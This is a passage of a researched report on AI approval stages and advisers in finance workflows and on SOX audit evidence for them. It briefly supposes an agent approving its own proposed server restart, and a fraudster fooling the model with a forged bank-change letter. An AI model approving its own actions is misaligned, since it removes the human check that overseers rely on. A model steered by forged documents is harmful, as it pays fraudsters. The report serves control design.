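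Microsoft's FAQ lists wrong decisions and inconsistent outcomes on similar requests among the problems to expect, so its claim that the AI "follows your rules exactly" is overstated. The FAQ also says that an AI stage doesn't learn from experience, so it repeats a mistake until somebody changes the instructions. A company should therefore regularly check a sample of the model's approvals as well as its rejections. Power Automate logs the approvals with their rationales.

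For small expense claims, an AI approver is probably better than a manager who approves everything, provided that a person reviews the claims it rejects or can't decide. If the company wrongly reimburses an $80 dinner, it can usually recover the money from the employee, but it has no such leverage over a fraudster who has received $7,200.

### AI advice to a human approver

ServiceNow also uses AI in approvals, but leaves the decision to a person. Its approval assistance agent lets employees handle their pending approval requests in a chat. According to ServiceNow's *Approval assistance AI agent*, it retrieves the details of a request, checks them against the company's help articles and shows a checklist with links to those articles. The approver then presses a button or types "Approve" or "Reject", according to ServiceNow's *Platform Approval assistance AI agent*.

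This agent can record approvals, and ServiceNow blocks third-party agents from using it by default. A company should keep that default. Otherwise, an agent that proposes a server restart might find a way to approve its own proposal.

Another ServiceNow feature goes further and recommends whether security staff should let a team postpone fixing a known flaw. The approver also gets a confidence score and the reasons for the recommendation, according to ServiceNow's *Approval recommendations using generative AI*. The feature is on by default. ServiceNow's *Generate approval recommendations with generative AI* tells the approver to review the recommendation and then approve or reject based on it.

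The recommendation is based partly on how often the company approved similar requests in the past. If staff have approved nearly everything out of habit, that history will favor approval, and each new approval adds to it. The feature also uses comments from earlier approvers, so when there are two levels of approval, the second approver may get advice that repeats the first approver's opinion. This makes the second check less independent.

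Few studies have tested such advice directly on approval queues, so it is hard to say precisely whether it sways approvers. Hossain and colleagues compared two displays, neither of which recommended an answer. Reviewers were right 80.8% of the time when the display arranged the facts to show the consequence and 77.5% when it listed the same facts in order, a gap that could be due to chance. The older cockpit experiment and the study with the doctored resume, both described earlier, suggest that people often follow a system that is wrong.

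Following the advice can still produce good results. Suppose the model recognizes 90% of bad requests, a person alone recognizes 60%, and their errors are independent:

| How the person uses the advice | Bad requests stopped | If a fraudster has fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 90% | 0% |
| Ignores it | 60% | 60% |
| Rejects if either of them objects | 96% | 60% |

An approver who always follows the model's advice does better than one who ignores it, until somebody finds a way to fool the model. The approver then provides no check, although the record still shows a human decision. To get the benefit in the last row, the approver has to form an opinion before seeing the model's. The approval application could hide the recommendation until the approver has entered an answer, and ask for a second look only if the two disagree.

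A model can also list problems without giving a verdict. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policies and reports policy exceptions, missing information and possible violations. An approver can check a specific finding such as "The guarantee is unsigned", whereas a verdict such as "Reject, 87% confidence" mostly encourages them to agree. An empty list can still make the approver less careful.

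A company can measure how much an AI's recommendations sway managers by attaching a wrong recommendation to some of the planted test requests described earlier and none to the others. If managers stop 60% of the bad requests that come without a recommendation but only 20% of those the AI recommends approving, the recommendations are swaying them, and the company should hide them until the managers have answered.

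## Approval records as evidence of financial control

In February, an auditor may ask the company to show that a manager approved the $7,200 payment in December. For companies listed in the United States, the duty to provide such evidence comes mainly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

### What the law requires

Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. They must also report any fraud by managers, or by other employees with a significant role in those controls.

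Section 404 also requires management to state in each annual report whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give an opinion too, but many smaller companies need only management's assessment.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the act, defines this kind of control to include reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as management has authorized. US securities law accepts "general or specific" authorization, so a written rule that releases routine invoices can count, and a person doesn't have to approve every payment. The company then has to show that someone with authority approved the rule and that each payment met its conditions.

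Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's guide, treats an agent as in scope for financial controls if it records a transaction, changes relevant master data or can affect a significant account. A supplier's bank details are master data, so an agent that updates them may be in scope even if it never pays anyone.

If the $7,200 goes to a fraudster, the accounts are wrong. The books show a paid invoice, but the company still owes the real supplier, and nobody has recorded a loss. The amount is far too small to matter to a listed company's investors, but the control weakness that allowed the payment might matter. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing these controls, requires auditors to judge a weakness by what could reasonably go wrong, including the total of the transactions exposed to it. If $300 million of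 payments a year pass through the same faulty approval step, the auditor has to consider that total. When a material misstatement is reasonably possible, the company has a "material weakness" and can't call its controls effective, even if it has lost no money.

### How an auditor tests an approval

The auditor first tests whether the control's design would prevent or detect a material error or fraud if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. A common method is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records. For invoice INV-7731, that could be from the clerk's chat to the company's ledger. The design might fail this test if the approval request leaves out the new bank account, however carefully the manager answers it, or if the workflow pays the invoice even if the manager rejects it.

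The auditor then tests whether the control operates as designed, and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. The PCAOB ranks the methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce:

| Method, weakest first | For the supplier payment |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the finance manager how they review new bank accounts |
| Observation | Watch the manager handle a request |
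| Inspection | Read the stored approvals and treasury's forms |
| Re-performance | Check the invoice, the account and the manager's limit again |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works, so a manager's assurance that they always check can't replace a record.

The auditor's opinion applies to the last day of the fiscal year, but the control must have operated long enough before then for the auditor to test it. If the auditor also relies on the control to check the accounts less, the evidence must cover the whole period of reliance. Auditors often test a control before year-end and then decide what more evidence they need for the remaining months. If a maker replaces the approval flow in October, the auditor therefore has a second control to consider and less time to test it.

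Auditors usually test a sample of payments. A sample with no skipped approvals is good evidence against a widespread failure but can easily miss a rare one. If 10% of payments had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of them only about 7% of the time (0.9 to the power of 25). If 2% had, it would include none about 60% of the time.

The auditor should also draw the sample from the bank's list of payments, then look for the matching approvals. If the auditor instead picks 25 items from the approval application, every one will have an approval, even if the agent paid 500 other invoices without requesting approval.

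### Four duties and one agent

Accountants usually divide a transaction into four duties, so that nobody can both take money and hide it:

| Duty | For the supplier payment | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Approve paying the invoice | The finance manager |
| Custody | Release money from the bank account | Treasury, or a restricted payment step |
| Recording | Enter the invoice and the payment in the books | Accounts payable |
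| Reconciliation | Compare the books with outside evidence | Someone with none of the other duties |

An agent can easily end up with several of these duties. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that agentic workflows can collapse traditionally separate roles into one process. If one agent updates the bank account, pays the invoice, posts the entry and reconciles the month, a forged letter that fools it once may go undetected at all four steps.

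Giving each duty to a different agent helps control permissions, because an agent that can only reconcile accounts can't make payments. It protects less against mistakes if the agents share a model, as KPMG also warns.

Reconciling the books with the supplier's own statement will expose the supplier fraud, because the supplier still lists the invoice as unpaid. A bank reconciliation won't expose it, since the books and the bank statement both show that $7,200 went out.

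It can be hard to tell who initiated a payment. Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay INV-7731, the agent works under the manager's account, and the manager then approves the payment. The log accurately shows the manager as both initiator and approver. If the agent has its own account, the log will show "payment agent" as the initiator and appear to separate the two roles, but the manager will still have approved their own request.

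The same log could also result from a more innocent case, if an agent working under the manager's account read an emailed invoice and proposed the payment without the manager asking for it. The manager would then be reviewing someone else's request. An auditor can't tell from the account name alone which case occurred. The company should record who or what started the run separately from the account the agent used, and have a second person approve the payment in either case.

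An agent and the person who configured it shouldn't normally count as two parties to an approval. If that person is dishonest, they could tell the agent to propose payments to an account they control and then approve them. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body, publishes the most commonly used framework for evaluating internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs.

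Accountants have long accepted software that matches invoices to purchase orders as a control, even though a programmer wrote it, because the programmer can't change the live version alone. A fixed workflow can be independent of its maker on the same condition. An agent is a harder case because a document it reads can also change what it does. It is safest to keep makers from approving their own agents' payments and to require a second person for any change to a live agent.

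### What a record has to show

The PCAOB's standard has no list of fields for an approval record, but its tests imply one. An auditor has to be able to work out what the approver decided, whether they had the right to decide it and whether the company then did the same thing. For the supplier payment, a complete record might look like this:

```
Action      pay INV-7731, $7,200.00, account ending 4471
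Started by  accounts clerk, in chat; agent account "ap-agent"
Approver    finance manager, signed in with a security key
Authority   limit $10,000 on December 7; approval policy 14
Shown       saved copy of the request, with the account
            change and treasury's phone check
Times       sent December 4, 16:40
            opened December 7, 09:11; decided 09:16
Decision    approved
Executed    December 7, 09:17; same amount and account;
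            bank reference 88213
```

The authority line needs a date because limits change. If the manager is promoted after the approval, an auditor who looks up the current limit will see the wrong one. The "Shown" line needs a saved copy because a link would open the current version of the supplier's record. The last line should come from the bank or the finance system, since a message from the agent shows only what the agent reported.

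Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* says a record of an AI model's decision needs the model and its version, the prompts, and the key inputs and outputs, as well as the approvals. COSO describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork" and warns against keeping so much that it undermines efficiency.

### What the platforms store

None of the four platforms produces this whole record by itself:

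| | Power Automate | Bedrock with Step Functions | ServiceNow | Salesforce flow approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | As text the maker wrote | The proposed call, for a limited time | In the record up for approval | In the record up for approval |
| Who decided | Responder's ID, name and email address | The application, unless it adds a name | The approver | The approver |
| What they saw | Title and details, but no copy of linked pages | Nothing | The record, which may have changed since | The record, if the flow locked it |
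| Decision and times | Yes | The returned result and its time | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that the action matched | In the run history | The application's own report | Only if the maker adds it | Only if the maker adds it |

The approver's spending authority is missing from all of them.

The second column is the weakest, because the workflow's log shows that an application returned the callback token, not that the finance manager made the decision. The auditor therefore also has to test the application's own log and find out who can edit it. If three applications return tokens under one shared account, the auditor can't even be sure which application returned a given token. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail.

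The records in the other columns are better but still need care. A ServiceNow change request may hold most of the evidence for a server restart, but staff can edit it after approval.

Companies often get some assurance about a vendor's software from a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect customers' accounts. KPMG says these reports may not cover all the risks of agents, and that vendors' AI certifications generally don't directly address the risks in a customer's financial process. For example, a report on Microsoft's controls can't show whether a customer's maker put the payment step in the workflow branch for approved requests.

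A vendor can also add AI to a product the company already uses. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an audit industry group, warns that "invisible AI" in everyday finance systems influences how work is routed and reviewed and what the evidence looks like. The company should check after updates that its approvals still go to the same people.

### Run histories that end before the audit

A run history is the best place to see what happened between an approval and a payment, but it is often deleted before the auditor needs it. Power Automate keeps it for about 30 days, and AWS Step Functions keeps the history of a finished Standard workflow for 90 days.

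If the auditor first visits on September 15 and wants to sample payments made since January 1, a 30-day history covers only about 12% of that period, and a 90-day history about 35%. Even the December 7 payment's history disappears from Power Automate around January 6, when the auditor may not have started the year-end work, and from Step Functions around March 7.

Approval requests last longer than the run history. In Power Automate, ServiceNow and Salesforce, they normally stay until someone deletes or archives them. Without the run history, an approval request still shows that the manager approved the payment, but not which account the flow paid.

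SOX doesn't set a single retention period for a company's approval records. SEC rules require management to keep enough evidence to reasonably support its assessment of internal controls over financial reporting, and auditors must keep their audit papers for seven years. Many companies also keep their own records for seven years, which is a sensible default for payment approvals, though tax law or a lawsuit may require longer.

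The workflow should therefore export its evidence while it runs:

- **Before the request goes out:** the proposed call, who or what started the run, and a copy of what the approver will see.
- **When the answer arrives:** the approver's identity, their limit on that day, the decision and the times.
- **After the action:** the bank's confirmation and the result of comparing it with the approved call.
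- **Whenever something changes:** the new version of the flow, its prompts and models, the list of approvers, and who approved the change.

The workflow shouldn't pay if it can't save the first two. The export should include rejected and expired requests, because they are some of the only evidence that approvers don't approve every request. The agent, the maker and the approvers shouldn't be able to edit the stored copies. Someone should compare the exports with the bank's payments every month, since an export that failed in March is much easier to repair in April than the following February.

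KPMG suggests that management determine, before or during deployment, which logs of agents' actions exist and how long to keep them. This matters most with Bedrock Agents, because an auditor can't recover expired session data.

### Can an AI stage be a control?

The PCAOB's tests refer to the authority and competence of the person performing a control. A language model has neither in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't rule out an AI stage, because auditors already accept automated controls. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the company manages changes to its systems well.

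Ordinary code behaves consistently, so an auditor can learn a lot from a few tests. The PCAOB lets auditors build on those results when they test such controls in later years. A few tests are less informative for a model, because it may answer differently the second time and its vendor may update it. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes advice from the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' association, on this difference between AI and standard automation and how it may affect the auditor's risk assessment.

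COSO offers a useful test of how much evidence a company needs. It says a company relies on AI when management depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. Three versions of an expense approval show the difference:

| Approval | Does the company rely on the AI? |
|---|---|
| The AI stage approves the claim and the company pays | Yes |
| A manager approves after reading only the AI's result | Yes |
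| A manager checks the receipts, or a sample of them, and documents it | No |

The second row follows from COSO's example, in which management approves journal entries using only the AI's matches. Adding a person therefore doesn't reduce the evidence the company needs unless that person does their own checking. When a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works.

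An AI stage could probably meet this standard for small expense claims. COSO describes a similar arrangement for matching entries in the accounts. The AI posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a new round of sampling. Microsoft's default, which passes undecided requests to the next stage, would be hard to defend under these rules if no person reviewed them next.

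Testing the stage also takes more cases than a maker might expect. If a model catches all 50 improper claims in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%. The maker has to repeat the test when the model or the instructions change.

An AI stage would be a poor main control for the supplier payment, even with perfect records, because the documents it reads don't show who owns the bank account.

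### Approval in two seconds

A manager who approves a payment two seconds after opening the request still leaves a record with the right name, time and decision. Whether that approval counts as performing the control depends on what the control required the manager to do.

If the company only wants a budget owner to consent to an expense they already know about, a two-second approval may be enough, and the click still makes a named person accountable. But if the company's written procedure says that the manager compares the bank account with earlier payments and reads treasury's phone check, two seconds is too short, and the control didn't operate as designed. The PCAOB doesn't expect perfection, and one such approval might not matter. If most approvals look like this, the company is relying on a control that its managers aren't performing.

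Changing the procedure to say that the manager "reviews the request" would make a two-second approval harder to criticize, but the control may then fail the design test, because a vague review isn't designed to catch a new bank account.

Ordinary audit tests can miss cursory approvals. An auditor who re-checks 25 legitimate payments will agree with the manager on all 25, even if the manager read none of them. Records of specific checks, such as the phone number treasury called and the account digits the supplier confirmed, are better evidence, and results from planted test requests are better still.

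Decision times can also be misleading. A manager may read a request on a phone at breakfast, then reopen it later and approve it two seconds after that. The application should record every time the manager opens the request, not only the last.

The problem is greater when a model has made a recommendation. If a manager approves it in two seconds, that fits COSO's description of relying on AI, so the company needs evidence about the model as well as a record of the manager's approval.

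### Where the guidance differs

The official bodies have given principles rather than detailed rules. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that an SEC official said in June 2026 that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance. The official pointed companies to COSO's framework and existing SEC guidance, and said reminders would probably follow.

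In a December 3 statement, SEC chief accountant Kurt Hohl said that management can't shift responsibility for its accounts to a technology vendor, according to a Chinese news summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). He said companies should strengthen human review while a system's reliability is unproven. They may later stop checking every output in real time, but they can't remove human oversight. Hohl called over-reliance on AI a failure of human accountability. His position leaves room for an AI stage that approves small claims, provided that people keep testing and monitoring it.

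The PCAOB has moved more slowly. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), a board member said it had fallen behind and that audit firms needed clear guidance. CalCPA, California's association of accountants, says that older standards still largely govern AI in audits. The board asked for public comments in 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that many of the replies named AI as the top priority.

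The clearest disagreement is about what to test. FEI, an association of finance executives, published a framework in June 2026 that favors checking an AI system's results over auditing its inner workings. EY, one of the largest audit firms, reads COSO as requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments, not just validation of final outputs. For an AI stage, FEI's approach would mean running claims with known answers through the model. EY's reading would also mean storing how the model reached each decision.

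COSO recommends both performance tests and logs. Testing an AI stage's results is probably the better way to find out whether it works, because a model's written rationale may not reflect what drove its decision. Investigating a bad approval still requires stored inputs and versions.

FEI and COSO also list comparing the outputs of two models as a way to validate AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because different models often make the same mistakes. COSO allows comparison with a fixed algorithm too, which is better wherever such an algorithm can do the job.

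The firms also differ on where people belong in the process. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* reserves human approval of each output for areas that need a lot of judgment. For high-volume work with clear rules, it has people monitor the process and handle exceptions. The evidence then consists of exception logs instead of a reviewer's sign-off on each item. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* expects a gradual shift from heavy reliance on human review toward automated and AI-based controls. For decisions with a significant impact, COSO is more cautious and suggests keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision.

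Because so much is unsettled, Deloitte advises companies to agree early with internal and external auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence. For an approval flow, the company should do this before the first payment, because it can't later recreate an approval screen that wasn't saved.
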